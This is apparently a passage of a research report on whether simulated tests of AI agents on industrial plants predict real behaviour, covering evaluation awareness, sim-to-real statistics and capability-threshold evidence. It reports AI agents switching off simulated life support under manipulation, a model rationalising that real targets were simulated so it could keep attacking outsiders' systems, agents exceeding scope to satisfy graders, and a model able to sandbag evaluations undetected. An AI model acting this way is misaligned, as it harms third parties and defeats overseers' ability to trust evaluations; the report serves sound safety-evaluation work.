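Only one of these measurements comes from anything like an industrial plant. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (Habdank, 2026), agents ran the life support of a simulated lunar habitat, which included removing carbon dioxide, generating oxygen and processing water. This life support system is a small process plant, but the study did not test a water works, a substation or a refinery.

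In early trials, agents worked out that the habitat was simulated, and Habdank corrected the details that had revealed this. After that, the agents' written reports used the word "simulation" or a close variant in three of 672 episodes. For some models, Habdank could also read a record of the reasoning behind the reports. The table counts episodes in which that reasoning used such words during the first six shifts, before anyone tried to manipulate the agent.

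| Model | Episodes mentioning a simulation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 of 33 | 3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 11 of 140 | 8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 14 of 69 | 20% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 25 of 74 | 34% |
| Grok 4.7 | 54 of 72 | 75% |

Anyone who read only the reports would have concluded that the corrections had worked. Counting words like "simulation" is a rough method, because an agent might use them to describe its own model of the plant, or suspect a test without using them. Still, Grok 4.7 used such words far more often than Grok 4.6 in the same environment, so a simulation that seems convincing to one model may not convince its successor.

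Later in each episode, the agent received messages urging it to stop protecting the crew. Grok 4.7 switched off life support in all six episodes where the instructions presented the source of the messages as trusted, and in none of the six where the same messages came from a peer. Five of the six agents in each set had mentioned a simulation beforehand, so that can't explain the difference. Only one agent in each set didn't mention a simulation, which is too few to show much about how recognizing a simulation affects behavior.

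### Cues that might give a simulated plant away

*Improving Evaluation Realism* distinguishes an agent's awareness of being tested that comes from an unrealistic environment from awareness that comes from the task itself. Better simulation can reduce the first kind, but the second could remain even in a perfect copy of a plant if the agent's first hour contained only a dangerous fault and a tempting shortcut.

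| Possible cue | Evidence from Habdank or Alt |
|---|---|
| Equipment readings at zero when the agent starts | Agents noticed |
| Clock that counts from zero or stands still | Agents noticed |
| Placeholder names for people or sensors | Agents noticed |
| Naming style of a known simulator | One agent identified the simulator |
| Quantities or units that disagree | Agents noticed |
| Hazard that appears at once | Models often suspected a test |
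| Unrealistic camera images | Models rarely commented |
| Unusually tidy equipment names | None |
| No colleagues, phone calls or shift changes | None |
| No routine work besides one obvious objective | Indirect: Alt added routine tasks to reduce suspicion |
| No nuisance alarms or worn equipment | None |

Neither researcher changed one cue at a time and measured the effect, so even the cues that agents noticed have not had a controlled test. The rows with no evidence are plausible guesses. The comparison of simulations with working facilities showed that simulated plants usually leave out staff, wear and maintenance, so these guesses deserve attention.

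Some of these cues also occur at real plants. Equipment reads zero during a shutdown, a failed sensor can repeat one value for hours, and an old controller may have the wrong date. An agent could therefore mistake a real plant for a simulation.

### Tests in which the outside systems were real

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI disclosed cybersecurity tests in which agents had acted on real systems belonging to outsiders. The disclosures did not describe any of these systems as a plant's controls, but the cases show how agents can reason when a test has real consequences.

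Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three models that responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Anthropic had wrongly told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. An internal research model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped.

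Anthropic at first attributed the incidents largely to the models' false belief that they were in a simulation. It later withdrew much of that explanation and said it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original record with the evidence altered. Stronger evidence that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the preceding task, were much more likely to judge the environment real. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue.

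The reruns also suggest that the research model's decision to stop was luck, because it continued in most of them. Opus 4.7 already accepted that the target was real, but it went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

AISI's *Incident Report* counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most belonged to one sustained line of activity, so they are not 19 independent examples. AISI's analysis so far gives a mixed picture, and AISI cannot yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test.

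In OpenAI's case, agents knew they were in a test and reasoned about how it would be graded. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many continued after finding the answer because they wrongly thought the grader required more. One agent noted in its reasoning that the system belonged to a third party and was "potentially outside intended scope". An agent can therefore recognise both that it is in a test and that its target is real, and may still prioritise the grade.

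### Caution and recklessness on site

An agent may act cautiously in a simulated plant because the situation looks like a safety test. At a working site, a doubtful sensor reading might arrive among dozens of nuisance alarms, when the agent has a production target to meet and no sign that it is being tested. Reading the agent's reasoning can reveal some cases where it recognized a test, but reasoning that doesn't mention a test is not evidence that the agent will be as cautious at a real site.

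Reckless behaviour in a simulation is also hard to interpret, because the agent may have concluded that nothing was at stake. In Anthropic's simulated replication of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were right, Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world. A plant owner still shouldn't dismiss such a result outright, because in the original incident Mythos 5 also called its environment simulated and was wrong.

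Mistaking a real plant for a simulated one would be especially dangerous in an agent that operates equipment. Mythos 5 treated the current year as a sign that its situation was staged, and any deployed agent runs at a date later than most or all of its training data. The narrow controllers at Yokkaichi and on TCV could not make this mistake because they responded only to their measurements.

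## How to measure whether a simulation predicts real results

Robotics researchers often run the same AI models in a simulator and on a real robot, then calculate how well the simulated results predict the real ones. Evaluators could do the same with simulated plants. But this comparison is only one of several steps needed to get from an agent's score to a claim about a real facility.

### From a score to a claim

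Specialists in educational testing lay out these steps using Michael Kane's validity argument, which involves writing down each assumption behind a claim and then looking for evidence for it. For example, a pass on a 40-minute driving test supports the claim "this person can drive safely" only if the examiner marked the drive correctly, the learner would also pass on another day, the route required the skills that ordinary driving needs, and the learner drives the same way with no examiner in the car.

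The claim "this agent could disrupt a water plant" might need five steps:

| Step | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The agent really did what its score records | Records that the agent cannot alter |
| It could do so again | Repeated runs |
| The test required the skills that a disruption requires | Review by plant engineers, comparison with past attacks |
| It could do the same at a real plant | The same agents' results in simulation and at a plant |
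| The effect would disrupt the plant | Knowledge of the plant's storage, protection and staff |

Published tests provide much more evidence for the first two steps than for the last three. Under Kane's rule, strong evidence for one step can't make up for weak evidence for another. For example, 500 more simulated runs would strengthen the evidence for the second step but not the fourth.

The evidence needed also depends on the claim. One undisputed success at a real plant would prove that an agent could disrupt that plant. A claim that the agent would succeed in 30% of attempts requires many more results, and a claim about water plants in general requires results from more than one plant.

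The steps of an argument can also fail to connect. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) applies Kane's approach to AI and points out that different groups often produce the evidence for different steps, and somebody later combines that evidence into one argument. For example, separate tests of company networks and of substation servers do not together test the whole attack.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) sorts evidence using three types of validity from a framework that Salaudeen and colleagues published in 2025. Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, content validity is whether it covers every relevant part, and external validity is whether the findings hold in other settings. The paper leaves out a fourth type, criterion validity, which is agreement with an accepted standard,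 because no such standard exists for loss of control. For attacks on plants and the operation of plants, what happens at the real plant can in principle serve as the standard.

As of early December 2026, no published test of language-model agents on industrial control systems appears to compare the same agents' results in simulation and at a working facility. Keppler et al. and Lee et al. used only simulations, and Anthropic gives no such comparison for the model water plant. *PLCBench* comes closest. Zhou et al. ran the same agents against a software controller and real PLCs, but simulated the physical process in both cases.

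*FactoryBench* (2026) has paired industrial data from 1,155 movements of a real robot arm and a simulated copy. The simulated hand was off by about 13 millimetres on average, and its orientation was much less accurate. But the simulator only replayed recorded movements, so the comparison measures how closely the simulated arm matched the real one. It does not show whether an agent that did well on one would do well on the other.

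The gap also exists outside industrial plants. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) surveyed AI agents that write programs for robots, laboratories and industrial controllers in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, and found that reports rarely state how simulated results relate to real ones. The best evidence on the fourth step therefore comes from the part of robotics that has measured this relationship.

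### Correlation between simulated and real success

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, tested whether a model that beats another in simulation also beats it on a real robot. They trained nine models to steer a small wheeled robot to a given point. They set up cardboard obstacles in a laboratory room in three arrangements and scanned each arrangement to make a virtual copy. Every model made the same five trips three times in each arrangement, both in the room and in the copy, for 810 runs in all. The real runs took 40.5 hours, and the simulated runs took less than a minute.

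Their measure is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the models' simulated and real results:

r = Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) ÷ √[Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)² × Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)²]

Sᵢ is model i's success rate in simulation, Rᵢ is its success rate in reality, and S̄ and R̄ are the averages over all the models. If the models that do better than average in simulation also do better than average in reality, r is positive. It is 1 when the points (Sᵢ, Rᵢ) lie exactly on a rising straight line. A value near 0 means simulated scores are little help in predicting which model will do better on the robot.

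The researchers began with the simulator from a 2019 robot navigation contest:

| Simulator | Correlation for success | Correlation for success and short routes | Pairs of models in the wrong order (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As used in the contest | 0.18 | 0.60 | 9 |
| After one correction | 0.84 | 0.88 | 5 |

In the contest simulator, a robot that hit a wall slid along it, whereas the real robot stopped when it touched something. The models had learned to use the sliding to cut corners, sometimes along routes that passed through obstacles. Nearly all the models also succeeded almost every time in simulation, so their scores could not reflect the large differences in their performance on the real robot. Booz Allen's laboratory factory would have the same problem as a way to rank models, because the models tested there met every objective.

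Turning off the unrealistic sliding produced the whole improvement. The researchers also tried adding random errors to the simulated robot's movements to imitate real motors, but the correlation was highest without these errors, perhaps because they were unlike the ones real motors make.

The figure of 0.84 is probably somewhat optimistic, because Kadian and colleagues chose the best of 22 combinations of settings using the same nine models and room used to calculate it. They still needed to check that combination on other models and rooms.

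A correlation means little when it is based on only a few agents. Tracey and colleagues measured the errors of three tokamak controllers both in simulation and on the real machine. The correlation between the two sets of errors is 0.79, but with only three controllers, unrelated numbers would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about 40% of the time.

### Good rankings and wrong rates

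Simulated success rates can correlate perfectly with real ones and still be far from them. If every agent succeeded exactly twice as often in the real facility as in simulation, the correlation coefficient r would be 1, but a plant owner who took the simulated rates as real ones would underestimate every agent's success rate by half.

Something close to this happened in SIMPLER, a set of simulated tests for robot arms described by Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*. They tested six models on tasks such as picking up a drink can. In one version of the simulator, which averages results over varied backgrounds and lighting, the results for the can were:

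| Model | Real success | Simulated success | Largest real gap to a model in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1, 15% trained | 92.0% | 81.3% | 6.7 points |
| RT-2-X | 90.7% | 82.3% | 5.3 points |
| RT-1, fully trained | 85.3% | 89.8% | 6.7 points |
| RT-1-X | 76.0% | 49.0% | 0 |
| Octo-Base | 29.3% | 0.6% | 16.0 points |
| RT-1, start of training | 13.3% | 2.2% | 16.0 points |

The simulated and real success rates have a correlation of 0.96, yet they differ by an average of 15 percentage points. Octo-Base almost never picked up the can in simulation but did so in 29% of real attempts. The same kind of error in an attack test would make a dangerous agent look harmless.

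The high correlation comes mostly from the wide spread between good and bad models. The simulator ranks the three best models in exactly the reverse of their real order. The differences in their real results are small enough to be due to chance, but people who compare agents are usually choosing among the best ones.

The last column of the table is the basis of a second statistic, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which measures how much the simulator's ranking errors matter. For two models i and j:

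V(i, j) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator puts them in the wrong order, and 0 if it does not

MMRV = average over all models i of the largest V(i, j)

For example, the simulator ranks the fully trained RT-1 above the 15% trained one, but the real order is the opposite. The violation is the real gap between them, 6.7 points. Averaging the six numbers in the last column gives 8.4 points, or an MMRV of 0.084. An MMRV of zero would mean the simulator ranked every pair in the right order.

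MMRV penalises a swap of neighbouring models more when the real gap between them is larger, whereas ordinary rank correlation treats a one-point gap and a fifty-point gap alike. MMRV also avoids a weakness of Pearson's r, which can be unstable when the models have similar real success rates (*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, 2026). Researchers therefore often report both MMRV and r, as *SimFoundry* (2026) does. But MMRV can't be larger than the difference in real success rate between the best and worst models. If ten models all succeed in 40% to 45% of real attempts, a simulator that ranks them at random will still have an MMRV of 0.05 or less.

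Neither statistic measures errors in the success rate. Li and colleagues accept this because they wanted a simulator to help developers compare models. A second version of SIMPLER, which matches the look of the real scene more closely, improved the correlation for the can to 0.98 and the MMRV to 0.031, but its simulated success rates were still wrong by about 13 percentage points on average. A plant owner could use a simulator like this to choose between two agents, but would also need the average error to estimate how often the chosen agent will fail. That error can be calculated from the same paired results.

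Real trials can also leave gaps in the data. In SIMPLER's drawer-opening tests, the operators stopped the real trials of one model after two attempts because it might have damaged the robot. At a plant, the agents most likely to cause harm would be the hardest to compare with their simulated results, because operators would stop their real trials early too.

### Correcting a simulation with a few real trials

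If a simulator is consistently too easy or too hard, a few real trials can show by how much. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method based on this idea, and Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, adapted it to robots. It needs a small number of paired trials, in which the agent faces the same situation once in reality and once in simulation, and a large number of extra trials in simulation only. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

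estimated real score = average score in the extra simulated trials + average of (real score − simulated score) in the paired trials

A robot arm tried to pick up toy kitchen items and got partial credit if it grasped an item but did not finish the task. In the first experiment, the average score was 0.246 on 60 real items, 0.188 on simulated copies of those items, and 0.174 on 700 other simulated items. The score was 0.058 lower on the simulated copies than on the real items, so adding that difference to the score on the other simulated items gives a corrected estimate of 0.174 + 0.058 = 0.232.

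An estimate also needs a margin of error. The usual approximation is:

standard error = √(variance of simulated scores ÷ number of extra simulated trials + variance of the differences ÷ number of paired trials)

Running more simulations shrinks only the first term. The second depends on the number of real trials and on how much the simulator's error varies. A simulator that always scores agents 20 points too high is easy to correct, but one that scores them 60 points too high on some days and 20 points too low on others is not.

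The town's water tank makes a small example, **with invented numbers**. Suppose an agent has to fill the tank before the morning peak without overflowing it. It succeeds in 600 of 1,000 simulated mornings, or 60%. The company also lets it try on ten real mornings, with an operator standing by, and simulates the same ten mornings:

| Result | Mornings |
|---|---|
| Succeeded in both | 4 |
| Succeeded only in the simulation | 2 |
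| Succeeded only at the real tank | 0 |
| Failed in both | 4 |

On the two mornings when the results differ, the real pump was too worn to fill the tank in time. The average difference is −2 ÷ 10, or −20 points, so the corrected estimate is 60% − 20% = 40%. Taking two standard errors on either side gives a rough 95% interval:

| Trials used (invented) | Estimate | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
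| 10 real mornings alone | 40% | 7% to 73% |
| 10 pairs and 1,000 extra simulations | 40% | 13% to 67% |
| 10 pairs and 1,000,000 extra simulations | 40% | 13% to 67% |
| 100 pairs in the same proportions and 1,000 extra simulations | 40% | 31% to 49% |

The simulations help a little, but increasing their number from a thousand to a million makes almost no difference, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from having only ten real mornings. Even these intervals are too narrow, since the approximation is unreliable for so few trials. Badithela and colleagues used a stricter method that is valid for small samples.

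The reported gains were modest. In the first experiment, where the correlation between paired results was fairly high at 0.7, adding 700 simulated trials to 60 real ones cut the width of the 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Running a quarter to a third more real trials would have narrowed it by about as much.

In another experiment, adding simulations did not help. The model almost always succeeded, with an average score of 0.98 on the real robot and 0.93 in the simulator. Although the averages were close, the correlation between individual real and simulated results was about zero, so simulated results could not be used to predict which attempts would fail. The differences between real and simulated scores varied more than the real scores did, and real trials alone gave a narrower interval. This is discouraging for using the method on a reliable plant operator, because the company needs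 to predict that agent's rare failures.

Running sixty paired attacks on a working water plant is not feasible, but paired trials of an agent that only advises the operators are much more practical. At Yokkaichi, operators reviewed a controller's recommendations for six months, an approach that could have supplied many such trials.

### From one plant to another

The method also assumes that the paired trials are a random sample of the situations the claim is about. The ten mornings might be a fair sample of mornings at one tank, but they include no other tanks.

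Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent succeeds on 90% of mornings in half of all towns and on 10% in the rest, where the pumps are weaker. Its average over all towns is 50%. A company that ran a thousand real trials in one town would get a precise estimate of either 90% or 10%, and either would be far from that average. To estimate the average, the company would need to test in more towns, with fewer trials in each.

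A simulator that predicts real results well on one task may not do so on another. The version of SIMPLER that reached a correlation of 0.96 on the can task reached only 0.24 when the same six models had to open a drawer and put an apple inside. The version that matched the look of the scene reached 0.98 and 0.97 on the two tasks, so the problem was fixable, but nobody could have detected it from the can results alone.

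Later work has found similar differences. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulated results and 752 real attempts to pick up objects. For opening and closing things, where there were fewer real attempts, the correlation was positive but much less certain. In *X2Real* (2026), the correlation between one model's simulated and real success was 0.96 on general handling tasks and 0.74 across all tasks. The model put a spoon into a bowl in 100% of real attempts and 80% of simulated ones, but it did so differently in simulation than in reality. Similar success rates therefore don't guarantee that an agent would respond the same way if something went wrong.

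A simulation that predicts real results for some agents can still fail to do so for a new one. *AutoEval* (2025) tested a model that did very poorly at moving a toy aubergine in SIMPLER but often succeeded on the real robot. The paper concludes that SIMPLER's reliability depends on the model being tested. This is a serious problem for plant simulations, because evaluators will want to use them on agents built after the simulation was checked.

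There is little reason to expect plants to be easier to predict than robot arms. A robot arm in these studies has one table, a few objects and a task that lasts about a minute, and the researchers can reset everything and start again. Outside robot handling, *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) took a controller trained in simulation, tested it on a real system of connected devices and found a severe drop in performance. Even within *PLCBench*, results on the software controller predicted results well for one PLC and badly for two others.

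Some researchers use a second simulator when real trials are impractical. *SimEX* (2026) has an AI agent develop its solution in one simulator, then tests the solution in another with different physics software, whose code the agent can't read. Researchers could check plant simulations the same way. If an agent's score fell sharply in the second version, its success probably depended on some peculiarity of the first. A similar score in both would be weaker evidence, because both simulators could easily omit the same part of the real plant, such as a float switch.

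### How much evidence a simulation needs

Engineers in other fields have had to decide when a simulation is good enough to rely on, and their standards require stronger evidence when more is at stake.

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) is the latest version of a standard that dates from 2008. According to NASA slides from 2010, the standard should cover simulations based on the risk of their intended use. Validas' *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?* describes a scale from 0 (insufficient evidence) to 4. For validation (comparison with the real system), level 4 means that all of the simulation's outputs agree well with real data across the full range of operation. The standard sets the level required for each kind of check at each level of risk, according to *I have not failed. I've just found 10,000 ways that won't work*, an article from the engineering simulation association NAFEMS.

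V&V 40, a standard the American Society of Mechanical Engineers wrote for medical devices, leaves it to the organisation using the model to judge the risk. Slides on the IMAG wiki divide that risk into how much the simulation influences the decision and how bad the result would be if the simulation were wrong. CMAC's *Stage 3*, guidance from a university manufacturing centre, uses the same two parts to set how much checking a model needs.

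For example, the one-line model of the town's tank predicts that an operator has about 17 minutes to react if the pump sticks on. If the company uses that figure in a training exercise, and the tank also has an alarm and a float switch, a rough check of the inflow is enough. If the company uses it to justify leaving the site unstaffed at night, the decision depends far more on the figure and an error could flood the street. That use calls for measurements at the real tank, with the real pump, at several times of day. The maturity schemes for testbeds, by contrast, rate how a testbed was built, regardless of what decision depends on it.

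A plant simulation can meet a high standard for its physics and still mispredict how an agent will behave in the real plant. The standards were written with physical systems in mind, and a language model, unlike a tank, might behave differently in a simulation. NASA (2026) has added advice on AI models to the handbook that accompanies its standard. Attacks also push a plant into conditions for which there may be no real data. The National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) lists validation in conditions beyond the existing data as needing more research. The report also calls for validation to continue throughout a digital twin's life, and the National Academies' briefing slides add that the methods must adapt when the model, the data or the decision changes. In an agent test, a new version of the agent is one such change.

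*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) applies the same idea to AI regulation. It proposes a "Validity Case", a written account of the evidence for each important claim. Developers would supply evidence of an AI system's abilities and limits, and the organisation using the system would have to justify relying on that evidence at its own site. The evidence required depends on how severe an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it and what the alternatives are, so the paper sets no universal pass mark. The paper also warns against averaging everything into one risk score, which can hide a serious weakness behind several strengths.

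The paper also has a useful rule for wide intervals, which is to check whether the same action would be justified under every possibility the evidence leaves open. In the invented example, the agent's success rate could be anywhere from 13% to 67%. A company deciding whether to let the agent fill the tank unsupervised doesn't need a narrower interval, because even 67% is far too low, but it might well need one to decide whether to spend another month improving the agent.

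When the necessary evidence is impossible to get, the V&V 40 slides recommend redefining what the simulation is for, which changes the risk and therefore the evidence required. An evaluator who can't run paired trials at a water plant could replace "this agent could disrupt a water plant" with a narrower claim that is less interesting but fully testable in a laboratory: "this agent can change the water level in this simulated tank through this make of PLC, once it has network access".

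## What capability-threshold decisions need from these tests

AI developers test new models partly to decide what safeguards a release needs. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a framework built around capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for added safeguards. A test in a simulated plant could help show that a model has passed such a threshold or that it has not, but these two conclusions need very different evidence.

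### Cyber thresholds in the developers' frameworks

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares the thresholds of six member developers in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Most of the frameworks have thresholds for greatly helping people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and for carrying out a whole attack without human help. Nearly every company also treats discovering zero-days, flaws still unknown to the software's maker, as a major step.

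| Developer and level | Cyber threshold, in brief |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical | Develops working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
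| Anthropic | None in the policy of July 2026 |

The thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The Forum's comparison was accurate in January, but its wording on destructive cyberattacks comes from a version of the policy that Anthropic replaced in February. Anthropic can still test for cyber risks and protect against them without a cyber threshold. It has also committed to publishing its criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks it assesses.

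Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) measures added harm against a world without generative AI. An agent's success rate in a simulated plant can't measure that added harm, because it doesn't show how well the same attackers would have done without the agent. Forescout's experiment with the PLC exploit didn't show this either.

None of the thresholds in the Forum's comparison mentions industrial control systems, and only Microsoft's mentions critical infrastructure. Their emphasis on zero-days also fits operational technology poorly. GPT 5.5 needed no zero-days for its attacks in *PLCBench*, and the first model OpenAI designated as Critical was a later one, GPT-6 Astra. A model may therefore be able to disturb an industrial process well before it can break into a hardened browser.

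The frameworks leave a lot to judgement. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to combine several kinds of evidence because a single evaluation is unlikely to be enough, but it acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination would be sufficient. Google runs "early warning evaluations" and sets alert thresholds below the level that matters, so it has time to respond before a model reaches that level. It accepts that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

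### Why failures prove less than successes

A single success can show that a model has an ability if the model actually used that ability and the test conditions match the threshold. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra show why both need checking.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which Astra had to find unknown flaws in a widely used browser and turn them into a working attack. It succeeded after 29 hours, but experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They had Astra adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Without the second attempt, a critic could reasonably have said that the target was not hardened.

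Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether models can exploit known flaws in a browser component. OpenAI suspected that memory had inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra did far better on it than the previous model.

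It is harder to show that a model lacks an ability, because an able model can still fail. If the runs are independent, the chance that it fails all of them is:

chance of failing every run = (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is the chance that a model with the ability succeeds in one run, and n is the number of runs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can complete the control-system part of a cyber range 80% of the time but gets through the office network in front of it only 10% of the time. Its chance of finishing the range is 8%, so it has a 43% chance of failing ten times in a row. If evaluators start the same model inside the control network, the chance of ten straight failures falls to about one in ten million. Ten failures are therefore much stronger evidence that a model lacks control-system skill when the test starts inside the control network. This is why Mythos Preview's early failure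 on Cooling Tower was weak evidence about its OT skill.

Wrongly concluding that a model has not passed a threshold can also have serious consequences. Google's framework treats a model that reaches none of the listed capability levels as an acceptable risk for further development and release. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* likewise allowed release under existing safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. From 2024, Anthropic required a positive argument that the model was that far away, because tests chosen in advance might miss new risks.

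Developers can also act before concluding whether a model meets a capability threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. It had reached that view the night before, based on tests from the previous few days. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. In the meantime, it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its protections.

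Applied to a test on an industrial control system, the two conclusions make nearly opposite demands:

| | To conclude that the model has passed | To conclude that it has not |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | One genuine success may be enough | Failures in enough runs that an able model would probably have succeeded |
| Target | At least as hard as the threshold describes | No harder than the threshold describes, and known to be beatable |
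| Tools and information | Nothing that a real attacker could not get | Everything that a real attacker could get |
| Starting point | Somewhere an attacker could plausibly reach | Close enough to the controls for the model to attempt the OT steps |
| Main errors to check for | Cheating, or recalling a published answer | Missing tools, refusals, deliberate underperformance |

*PLCBench* meets some of the requirements in the right-hand column, because its agents started with access to the PLC and had achievable objectives. But it limits agents' actions and scores refusals as failures, which would weaken any claim that a model lacked the ability.

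Both columns apply to a threshold for what a model can do by itself. Supporting a claim about how much the model helps a person would also require comparing people who work with it to people who work without it.

### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is the work evaluators do to bring out a model's full ability, such as giving it suitable tools and enough time. More runs don't make up for weak elicitation. An agent that lacks the right tool may fail every time for that same reason, so the runs are not independent, and a thousand failures provide little more evidence about the model's ability than one.

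Booz Allen found a striking example in a test of 18 American and Chinese models, published as Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). Each model attacked a defended corporate network from its own machine, typing one command at a time with no ready-made tools. Its overall score, the Cyber Weapon Index, was an average:

index = (vulnerability research score + intrusion score) ÷ 2

The vulnerability research score measured whether the model could find flaws in compiled software. The intrusion score used the network's logs to measure how far the model got through the network. Claude Mythos came first with 80, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13. When Booz Allen then paired Claude Sonnet with an attack harness, a scaffold built for hacking, Sonnet's performance rivalled that of Mythos.

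The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* concludes that the harness closed a gap of 67 points. That probably goes too far, because Booz Allen gives no score for the finding and discusses it in terms of carrying out intrusions. Sonnet 5 had scored 0 for vulnerability research and 27 for intrusion. If the harness had raised its intrusion score to Mythos's 86 and left the other score at 0, its index would have been 43, which would still have moved it from 15th place to fourth.

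The network was corporate, so the experiment doesn't show what a harness would add in a plant. *CritBench* provides some evidence about OT, because its protocol tools raised every model's score on the live tasks. A developer that had used only the basic scaffold could have badly underestimated some models' capabilities.

Refusals can hide ability too. In Booz Allen's tests, a general OpenAI model refused a task that required stealth, while a version tuned for cybersecurity carried it out. An evaluator who scored the refusal as a failure would have measured the model's safeguards instead of its skill.

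A model might also hold back on purpose. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately do badly in evaluations without its monitors detecting it. This doesn't show that Astra does so without being pushed, but it makes a low score harder to trust, especially if the model's written reasoning is the only check.

Developers broadly accept that they should try hard to bring out a model's ability when testing it. Google aims to test models with the scaffolds and computing power that people are likely to use. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. It thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low, and it began to track such gaps.

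A success is still valid if elicitation was weak, but too much help can undermine it. Testers can fairly include a harness because attackers can build or copy one. A tester who gave an agent a PLC manufacturer's source code or a plant's full drawings would have to argue that an attacker could get them too. In the browser test, OpenAI barred its experts from giving Astra ideas or steering its research, which makes the success much stronger evidence of what Astra can do alone.

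### Acting early or waiting for realistic targets

People who accept all of this can still disagree about how soon a developer should act. One view is that simulated results should count as an early warning, because proof from real plants would come only after an attack. Booz Allen similarly argues that a model is dangerous before it can complete a whole intrusion, because even part of one saves an attacker time and expertise. The opposing view is that tests on easy, undefended targets exaggerate the danger, so developers should require realistic tests before restricting a model. The Frontier Model Forum warns that cyber ranges without defenders may not reflect real conditions.

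Those who favour acting early can reply that many real plants are also poorly defended, and that a developer can't recall an open-weight model if the warning turns out to be right.

False alarms also cause problems. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate defensive work and to cause more friction at first than it ultimately intends. This could affect a water company that wanted to rehearse attacks on a model of its own plant, as the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory did with Claude. OpenAI's thresholds also refer to hardened targets, so a success against an undefended range does not show that an AI model has met them.

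The argument over Claude Mythos Preview gives some idea of how far benchmarks can be trusted. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well on many tests and that its release had not led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The benchmarks mostly measure exploit development, so the large jump Epoch AI found is in that ability.

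Some comparisons hid the difference because they used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and several benchmarks hid it because they were so easy for both models that neither could score much higher than the other. Both problems could affect a threshold decision. A developer should test the version it plans to release, and a test that every new model passes can't show which model is more capable.

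The evidence from outside the laboratory was harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, reports of serious software flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, after Anthropic had given some companies access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, so the rise could have come from greater effort instead of a better model. The model found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI therefore considers it unclear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws on a fixed budget. A developer that waited for field evidence could wait a long time without getting a clear answer.

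Epoch AI's index also has no OT result for Mythos Preview, because it uses the average number of steps completed on Cooling Tower and AISI had published only the number of full completions.

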